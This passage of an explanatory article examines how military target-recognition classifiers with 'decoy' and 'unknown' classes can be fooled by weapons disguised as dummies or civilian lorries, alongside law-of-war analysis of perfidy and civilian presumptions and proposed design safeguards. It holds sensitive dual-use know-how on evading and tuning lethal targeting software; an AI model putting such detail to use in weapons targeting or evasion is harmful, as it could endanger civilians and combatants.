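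A US attack on an alleged drug boat on 2 September 2025 made the disagreement public. The aircraft reportedly had no military markings and carried its weapons inside. It flew low over the boat, which turned back towards Venezuela, and then attacked, killing nine people on board. A second strike hit two survivors. Truthout's *Pentagon Conducted Lethal Boat Strike With Aircraft Disguised as Civilian Plane* quotes Steven Lepper, a former senior lawyer in the US Air Force, as saying that "shielding your identity is an element of perfidy". He reasons that a disguised aircraft can falsely reassure people who might otherwise have tried to escape or surrendered.

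According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the strikes were clearly unlawful for other reasons, and the law of war did not apply because there was no armed conflict. Even in an armed conflict, on this analysis, the attack would not have been perfidy. Perfidy requires an intention to gain an advantage from the false claim to protection, and US forces could sink such boats without any disguise. This second argument depends on a guess about the planners' intentions, which they have not explained.

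The second part matters more for disguised launchers. According to Just Security, the ban arguably covers only deception aimed at killing or wounding people, not deception used to attack objects, even if people die as a result. A launcher disguised as a lorry might therefore fall outside the ban if it fired only at parked aircraft.

### Lorries near Russian air bases

Ukraine did something close to this on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spider Web. Its security service smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them in the roofs of wooden cabins built to look like ordinary cargo. Civilian lorries, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying, took the cabins to petrol stations and lay-bys near four air bases. The roofs opened by remote control, 117 drones flew out, and the lorries then blew up. By Ukraine's account, the drones, which cost around $2,000 each, damaged or destroyed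 41 military aircraft worth about $7 billion.

An article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, treats the bombers as clearly lawful targets and leaves the perfidy question mostly to others. It argues that the law forbids using civilians as shields but has no matching rule for civilian objects, and that states seem to accept this. The US manual openly allows an army to use a civilian object for military purposes, "thereby converting it to a military objective". Using unwitting civilians as drivers may still raise the question of human shields.

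Israeli forces have also been accused of using civilian disguise. FPRI's *Fighting Irregular Wars* (2025) recounts the June 2024 rescue of hostages from Nuseirat in Gaza, in which some soldiers allegedly arrived in civilian vehicles and clothes. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, said this may have been perfidy. The Lieber Institute's *Israeli Hostage Rescue Mission and Perfidy* (2024) urged caution because much about the operation was still unknown a month later. Earlier in 2024, undercover Israeli forces dressed as civilians and medical staff killed three men in a West Bank hospital. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law asks whether the law of war governed that raid, since police may use disguises that soldiers may not.

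There is little public evidence of how the deceived side changed its targeting after any of these operations. The Lieber Institute expects Russia to rethink how it operates its remaining bombers, but that concerns how Russia protects aircraft, not how it treats lorries. Russia controls the roads around its own air bases, so its police can stop and search a lorry, which only delays the driver. An army that suspects lorries behind enemy lines may have only a drone's camera and a few seconds to decide whether to attack.

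Wartime intelligence reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends* describes anti-tank guns in Poland and France disguised as carts, some driven by soldiers dressed as civilians. Another report on Lone Sentry describes concrete blockhouses in North Africa built to look like local houses, with machine-gun openings low in each corner. Such reports give soldiers a reason to fire on carts and houses, but these older passages also do not record whether they did.

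### Narrowing a civilian class

Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It does not mention lorries, but its list only gives examples. Neither article defines doubt as a percentage, so designers cannot take a threshold from the treaty.

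Henckaerts' list of customary rules has no separate presumption for cases of doubt, so a state outside the Protocol could argue that it is not bound by one. The list does include the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Article 57 of the Protocol contains the same duty and also requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

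Suppose 1,000 civilian lorries and 10 launchers disguised as lorries use a road in a week. The classifier's "civilian lorry" class is broad at first, and misses most of the launchers. The designers then narrow it, so that a vehicle has to look more like an ordinary lorry before the software dismisses it. The figures are invented:

| Civilian class | Launchers flagged | Civilian lorries flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
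|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Narrow | 6 | 50 | 11% |

Narrowing the reject class finds four more launchers but also adds 40 civilian lorries to the list of possible targets. If the lorries were inflatable launchers instead, the same change would waste up to 40 missiles. A person who authorises each strike may catch many of the mistakes, but will rely partly on the software's label.

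An army that considered only its own costs might fire anyway. In the earlier example with cheap attack drones, attacking without a closer look was worthwhile if the chance of a real target was above 3.3%. At that threshold, the army would hit 29 civilian lorries for every launcher. The law forbids this. Even a vehicle with an 11% chance of being a launcher is probably a civilian lorry, and the army could not excuse the drivers' deaths as incidental harm, because it would have aimed at each of them.

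Article 51 bans using the presence or movements of civilians to shield military objectives, but if one side breaks this ban, the other still has its duties towards civilians. A launcher crew that slipped into a line of real lorries for cover would probably break the ban. Under Article 58, the side with the launchers must also keep them away from densely populated areas as far as feasible. A lorry disguise works best where there are plenty of lorries, which gives the crew a motive to move into or near those areas.

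### Whether software should treat an abused category differently

People who favour a change can point out that the law withdraws protection from objects that are misused. Civilian objects lose it for as long as they are military objectives, and medical transports lose it if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy. Software that kept dismissing every lorry after launchers had fired from several would give the enemy a dependable hiding place and a reason to disguise more launchers, which would put more civilian drivers at risk over time.

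Vehicles lose their legal protection individually, but a classifier's threshold applies to all of them. A nervous soldier at a checkpoint endangers the cars that reach it, but a changed threshold can endanger every lorry on the roads the drones patrol, within hours of an update. The mistakes may also be hard to discover afterwards, because a burnt lorry seen from the air could easily be recorded as a destroyed launcher and then used in the next round of training.

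Much of the disagreement depends on what treating lorries "differently" means. If the enemy is known to disguise launchers as lorries, that is a good reason to observe lorries for longer or from closer, and the duty to verify targets arguably requires it, but it does not justify attacking on weaker evidence. The two sides still differ over cases where the army has neither the time nor the drones for a second look. In those cases, the presumption of civilian use means letting the vehicle go, and some of the vehicles let go will be launchers that later kill people.

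Targeting software has the least room to change how it treats ambulances. The red cross works only if enemies spare the vehicle on sight, and even a harmless inspection can delay a patient. But painting a red cross on a van is much easier than building a convincing fake lorry, so software that always spares the emblem is easy to exploit. The main protection against that abuse is legal and political. A crew caught using a false emblem may be prosecuted, and enemies may stop sparing its army's real ambulances.

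## How designers can guard a reject class, and what it costs

A "decoy" label from software protects a tank only if nobody looks again, since the next drone can still find it. A decoy class may even make a disguised tank easier to find. A tank disguised as a dummy is on a list of perhaps a hundred apparent dummies, with coordinates, which an army can check one by one, whereas no army can inspect all of the thousand trees that might hide a tank under a good net.

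The theory of rejection began with the idea that a classifier could abstain from uncertain cases in exchange for a penalty. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits this idea to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. When a cheque reader passes a doubtful cheque to a clerk, the penalty is the clerk's time. A targeting system that drops every rejected object in effect assigns no penalty to rejection.

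Bendale and Boult, whose OpenMax method adds an "unknown" output, wrote that the handling of rejected inputs is "best left up to the operational system designer". They suggested asking a person to label them or using another kind of sensor. They also tried a second check that takes very little computation. OpenMax had rejected their altered photograph of a hammerhead shark, but after a slight blur it recognised the shark with a probability of 79%. Blurring removes faint pixel changes but would not counter a physical disguise such as a canvas cover.

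The argument is weakest for a weapon already in flight. A drone in its final dive has seconds to classify a target, and if it has lost contact with its operator, the operator cannot check the result. Safeguards that rely on a second look therefore suit reconnaissance, while a weapon depends mostly on how well its classifier is built.

### Separate labels with separate consequences

A known decoy, a patch of background and an unknown object call for different responses, so the software should report them separately.

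| Output | What happens next | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known decoy | The army holds fire, keeps the position on the map and looks again later | Drone time |
| Background | The system records nothing except a small random sample of images | Analysts' time |
| Unknown | A person or a second sensor takes a closer look | Delay, and a queue if there are many |

Designers should use "unknown" for both ambiguous objects, such as a tank that the classifier scores as 36% tank and 59% decoy, and unfamiliar ones, such as a zebra-striped truck. Neither kind of object is known to be harmless. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that a threshold may reject an image that differs only slightly from what the network learned, which is another reason not to treat "unknown" as "not a target".

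An adversary could respond by filling the queue of unknown objects. If analysts can check 50 a day and the enemy puts out 500 odd shapes, each object has a one in ten chance of being checked. The designers must then decide what to do with the other 450. If the system silently drops them, real equipment can escape attention by being classed as unknown. Lowering the threshold for accepting an object as a target shortens the queue, but the system then accepts more non-targets.

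### Evidence that an object is fake

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) explains that most novelty rejection methods detect the absence of familiar features. A sheet of canvas can hide those features on a real gun, so a "decoy" label should require positive evidence of fakeness that a real vehicle could hardly produce. An inflatable launcher swaying in the wind provides such evidence. Looking cold is not enough, because a real launcher can be cold too.

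Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, built a classifier that checks whether there is enough evidence for the class it predicted, not only whether the score is high. On pictures of birds, aircraft and other objects, this greatly reduced the number of unknown objects confidently classified as known, without rejecting more of the known ones. Designers could apply the same test to a "decoy" class. An object that resembles a decoy more than anything else, but shows no sign of being fake, would then be classified as "unknown" and get a closer look. The experiment did not involve disguises, so this use is untested.

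Computer security has gone further, because malware writers have long hidden malicious code among harmless features. Many detectors add up the evidence for and against a program, so enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. A target classifier that adds up evidence could miss a gun in the same way. If the barrel adds 5 points to the target score and each of six fake-looking details subtracts 1, the total is −1, and the details outweigh the barrel. If the software takes the largest value instead of the sum, the score stays at 5 however many details the enemy adds.

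Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built an Android malware detector this way. It feeds the largest values into a final step whose output cannot fall when its inputs rise. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded it. Earlier detectors of this type resisted evasion but performed worse. One lost about 13% of its detection rate because it could not count harmless features as evidence that a program was harmless. Herzog and colleagues report that their design avoids this loss.

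This defence would probably do more harm to a target classifier. If fake-looking details can never lower the target score, an inflatable gun with a convincing barrel also keeps a high score, and the false alarms that the decoy class was supposed to prevent come back. Such a score is better suited to choosing what to look at again than what to shoot. Herzog and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only add things, but an army can cover a real gun's barrel as well as add a fake seam.

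Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out what a designer would need in general. Let f be the detector's score and τ its alarm threshold. The detector is robust if, whenever an attacker can turn x into x′,

f(x) ≥ τ implies f(x′) ≥ τ

There are two ways to get this. The detector can use only features that the attacker can hardly change, or it can use features that the attacker can only increase, with a score that never falls as those features increase. Gimenez and colleagues also proved that every robust detector can be rewritten in the second form after suitable processing of its features, so the hard part is finding the features. They considered the first way hopeless for malware, because attackers can alter almost everything in a program. They chose 40 features for their own baseline, compared with several thousand in a common alternative.

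The first way looks more promising for tanks than for malware, since an army can't easily change a tank's weight or basic dimensions. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) supports the idea, again with malware. Detectors of malicious PDF files did significantly better against real evasion when the designers accounted for features that an attacker could not change without breaking the malicious function.

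The drawback is that fewer objects qualify as decoys. A distant, blurred dummy on a calm day shows no sign of being fake, so it draws a closer look or a missile. The enemy can also build dummies that sway less, although each would cost more.

### Making a missed target count for more

Ordinary training treats every wrong label alike. Designers can instead set a cost for each kind of mistake, for example by making "tank labelled decoy" twice as bad as "decoy labelled tank". If w is the ratio of the two costs and the probabilities are accurate, the software should choose "decoy" over "tank" only if

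z(decoy) − z(tank) > ln w

where z is the network's score for each class. The disguised tank described earlier scored 4 for tank and 4.5 for decoy, and the inflatable tank scored 4 and 5. With w = 2 the required gap is 0.69, so the software labels the disguised tank "tank" and still recognises the inflatable as a decoy. With w = 3 the gap is 1.1, and it calls both of them tanks.

In this example the weight works only within a narrow range. Even w = 10 demands only 2.3 points more than no weighting, so the enemy can counter it with a slightly better disguise. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that ordinary cost-sensitive classifiers are ineffective against adversaries, which is unsurprising because they share the weaknesses of other classifiers. Weighting is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and makes explicit how many wasted missiles the army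 will accept to avoid missing a tank. But it only moves the boundary between the two classes, so designers still need better evidence to separate them.

### Training on real equipment in disguise

Designers who worry about decoys usually train the classifier on decoys and undisguised real vehicles. They also need to train it on real vehicles disguised as decoys and test it with disguises that were not in the training set. Otherwise the classifier may have the same one-sided protection as the ATOM system in the laboratory experiments.

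The choice of training images can weaken a classifier even when no enemy interferes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in two standard collections of radar images and trained networks on what was left. The networks still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time among ten types in one collection and 63% of the time among 40 types in the other, because they had learned the ground around each vehicle. A network trained on the full images scored 97% on familiar scenes and 23% on new ones. When it was shown only the vehicle, it scored 31% on the new scenes.

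If an army photographs all its captured or imitation dummies on one training ground, the classifier may partly learn to associate that ground with decoys. With pictures of enemy dummies taken at the front, it may instead learn to associate decoys with the tree lines where the enemy puts them. It would then be more likely to mistake a real gun in one of those tree lines for a decoy, even if the gun were undisguised.

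Shaya also found that a network can misclassify vehicles when its training images show only some types from the radar's downward viewing angle. When most vehicle types had training images from the angle used in the test and a few did not, the network recognised only 9% of images of those few types, compared with 22% when no type had such images. It mostly assigned them to types it had seen from that angle. Similarly, a classifier trained on dummies seen from above and real guns seen from the side could mistake a gun seen from above for a dummy.

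The remedy is to photograph dummies, plain vehicles and disguised vehicles in the same places, from the same angles and at the same times. This is expensive because it takes crews, fuel, several sites and examples of enemy equipment, which may be scarce. Armies tend to have people who know about disguise, and these specialists could act as the opponent when the classifier is tested. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), for example, answered a question sent to a US defence information centre by someone who wanted both reliable target recognition and ways to defeat an enemy's.

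An enemy will eventually use a disguise that the classifier wasn't trained on. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the side that updates its models faster is likely to have the advantage. But each real gun disguised as a dummy that is added to the training data makes actual dummies a little harder to reject.

### Second sensors and later looks

A disguise designed for a camera may not work on radar or in infrared, as the Dutch tests on military vehicles suggested. But the benefit of a second sensor depends on how the designers combine the answers. Suppose a camera calls 80% of disguised guns decoys and a radar calls 30% of them decoys, and that each recognises 90% of the dummies. If their mistakes are independent, the two possible rules give very different results:

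| Rule for the label "decoy" | Disguised guns dismissed | Dummies dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 90% |
| Both sensors must agree | 24% | 81% |
| Either sensor is enough | 86% | 99% |

Requiring both sensors to agree before dismissing an object lets 19% of the dummies through instead of 10%, which means more wasted looks or missiles. If either sensor can dismiss an object alone, adding the radar makes the disguise slightly more effective than against the camera alone. These figures are invented and assume that the sensors err independently, which would not hold for a cover that deceives both at once. A second sensor also adds weight and cost, which matters for a drone that sells for a few thousand dollars.

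Watching a position over time can partly substitute for another sensor. An apparent gun that stays in place for weeks without anyone bringing ammunition is probably a dummy. But the "known decoy" label should apply to the object the drone saw, at the time it saw it, and not to the position, because the enemy can swap in a real gun. Designers can make the label expire after a set period, or after any gap in coverage long enough for a swap. If 100 positions carry the label and it lasts two days, the army needs about 50 looks a day to renew it. A shorter period gives the enemy less time to use a swapped gun but requires more flights.

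Comparing images automatically reduces this work but is not always reliable. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target detection in infrared video, notes that some methods for finding moving targets across several frames assume a consistent background and only a few targets, assumptions that real-time conditions violate. Smoke, camera movement and shifting shadows could all change the image when no swap has taken place. The enemy can also make harmless changes at many dummy positions and wait for the operators to lose interest.

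### Random checks and secrecy

An army that inspects only the rejected objects that look suspicious will miss convincing disguises. It should also inspect some rejected objects chosen at random, regardless of their scores. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the classifier rejects real equipment.

Suppose the army has rejected 300 objects, checks 30 of them at random and finds two guns. The best estimate is 20 guns among the 300, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 66. That range is too wide to guide fine adjustments, but it would show that something is wrong. The number of checks worth making depends on the payoffs in the inspection game. The enemy can defeat a random check only with a disguise that survives the closer look.

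Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to prepare a disguise. The article from the U.S. Naval Institute points out that someone disguising a ship would have no access to the opposing classifier or its predictions, and would have to work from a best-guess model of it. An army can keep its thresholds and training images secret and avoid publishing footage that reveals which cues gave a dummy away. Ukraine's defence ministry has already named the cues its drones use to recognise decoys, although an enemy could have guessed most of them.

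The enemy also learns from seeing which dummies get hit. An army could make this less informative by attacking a few recognised dummies with its cheapest drones, losing one drone per dummy. Secrecy also keeps outsiders and allies from finding faults in the system. It doesn't last, because drones crash and the enemy may recover their software. Designers should therefore test the classifier against people who know how it works, and treat secrecy as extra protection.

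### What training and proofs can promise

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, helps most against the kinds of alteration the designers included. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which acknowledges the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that this training also made its method much better at recognising unknown inputs.

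A less demanding approach works on a network that is already trained. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes ROSS, a method that adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and scores each one. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the scores are stable, as they tend to be for known objects. Unlike earlier methods of this type, ROSS resists attempts to make known objects look unknown about as well as attempts to make unknown objects look known. The table shows how well it separated known from unknown images while an attacker tried to get the known ones rejected. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

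| Noise added | No attack | Pixel changes up to 1.6% | Up to 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (0.025) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Medium (0.1) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Much (0.25) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The medium setting, which Stoica and colleagues chose, took about 1.2 times as long to run as a basic score. Under the stronger attack, the same underlying score fell to 0.26 without ROSS, so 0.57 with ROSS is a real improvement but still close to guessing. Adding more noise makes the results vary less, mainly because they become poor in all conditions.

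A proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. For classifiers with a reject option, the proof usually guarantees that an altered image will be either labelled correctly or rejected. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that allowing rejections makes such a guarantee less easy to achieve than it seems. If a classifier meets the guarantee for all changes up to size ε, it can be used to build one that gives the right label, with no rejections, for all changes up to ε/2.

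When the original system rejects an altered image, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses that label. The unaltered image lies within that range, so the search has at least one image to find. Every image in the range is also within ε of the unaltered one, so the system cannot have accepted any of them under a wrong label. The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks for which the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than anyone had built. Some of these detectors had already failed against stronger attacks.

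For a target classifier, the guarantee is useful only if a rejection leads to a check. Suppose "decoy" is a named class and "unknown" is the reject output. The guarantee then means that a slightly altered tank will be classified as "tank" or "unknown", never as "decoy". That is close to what an army wants if a person examines every unknown, but if the system drops the unknowns, a tank lost this way still satisfies the guarantee. Research still often treats rejection as the safe choice. *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls it preferable when there is too little evidence for a prediction.

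Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, showed how misleading the usual robustness test can be for classifiers that can reject images. One published digit reader rejected under 2% of normal images and scored 75.5% on that test, which allowed changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel. Yet changes of 0.02 or less could make it reject 99.3% of the digits. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize the rejection of altered images, most heavily for the smallest changes and less for larger ones. Reducing the penalty makes sense for a road sign that someone has made unreadable. But a tank in a thorough disguise is as dangerous as one in a poor disguise, so the penalty should stay at its maximum however large the change. By their definitions, the measure then becomes the ordinary one for classifiers without a reject option, in which every rejection is an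 error and the option gives no advantage.

Proofs can also concentrate on the mistake that matters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and take the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can turn the top label into the dangerous one. Here p₁ is the share of copies with the top label, p₂ is the share with the dangerous label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. Suppose 70% of the copies of a tank image come out as "tank", 25% as "truck" and 5% as "decoy". The guarantee against any wrong label reaches 0.60σ, and the guarantee against "decoy" alone reaches 1.08σ, about 80% further.

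These distances measure small changes to pixels, and a canvas cover changes an image by far more. Tramèr's proof doesn't cover even a visible patch, because the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance in the mathematical sense. The malware guarantees are closer to the military problem because they cover certain kinds of change, however large. A similar guarantee for a gun would need a list of the changes an army can and cannot make to it, which nobody has yet compiled.

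### A report that would reveal the weakness

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a reject class is easy to exploit. Designers could instead publish, or at least give their army, the share of real targets that ends up under each label, with and without disguise, beside the results for dummies and civilian vehicles. The figures here are invented:

| Label | Plain guns | Disguised guns | Dummy guns | Civilian lorries |
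|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 85% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Known decoy | 3% | 35% | 75% | 1% |
| Unknown | 7% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Background, or not detected | 5% | 10% | 3% | 90% |

The top row gives separate false-alarm rates for dummies and lorries, because a false alarm on a dummy wastes a missile, while one on a lorry may kill the driver. The second row shows that the disguise raises the share of guns labelled "known decoy" from 3% to 35%. With 200 independent observations of disguised guns, the 35% figure would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

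The report should also cover what happens after an object is labelled. Suppose every object labelled unknown gets a closer look, which recognises 80% of real guns. If only those objects get one, 48% of the disguised guns escape. If half of the objects labelled as known decoys also get one, 34% escape, but this requires about 38 extra looks per hundred dummies.

Shaya recommends reporting two controls beside any accuracy figure, one with the vehicle removed from the images and one with only the vehicle visible. If the software still labels an empty field "known decoy", it is relying on the background. Chen and colleagues suggest plotting results for changes of several sizes instead of just one. For disguises, these could range from a few hours' work to a full covering, so that an army can see how much effort the enemy needs to fool the software.

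### A gun replaces a dummy overnight

Suppose the enemy has 20 dummy guns in tree lines, and drones have correctly labelled them all as decoys. One night the enemy tows a dummy away and puts a real gun in its place, cold, silent and disguised as a dummy. A system that skips known decoy positions will not examine the gun.

A better system lets the labels lapse, because no drone watched the tree lines overnight. In the morning it classifies each position afresh. Before looking, it gives each one a 5% chance of holding the real gun. The new image comes out as "known decoy", which according to the test report happens to 35% of disguised guns and 75% of dummies. The odds that this position holds the gun are now

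(1/19) × (35/75) = 0.025

or a chance of about 2.4%. On its own, that would not justify a closer look at the example prices, where checking paid above 5%. But the drone also sees fresh wheel tracks leading to the position. If tracks are four times as likely after a swap, the chance rises to 8.9%, and a closer look is worth the flight.

The enemy can respond by driving a lorry to all 20 positions every night. The tracks then no longer help to pick out the gun, and the chance goes back to 2.4%. Doing this uses fuel and exposes the drivers to drones. A rule that an object can be labelled "decoy" only if it shows a positive sign of being fake would still help on a windy morning, when the inflatable dummies sway and the gun does not. On a calm morning, none of the 20 would show such a sign, so all of them would be labelled "unknown".

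Looking closely at all 20 would use 20 units and find one gun worth 20, so the army would break even. If it has only enough drones for six looks, it can start with any position where something besides the tracks has changed and choose the rest at random. When the gun fires, the army should match the shot to that morning's image, which gives the designers a confirmed picture of a real gun that their classifier labeled a dummy.
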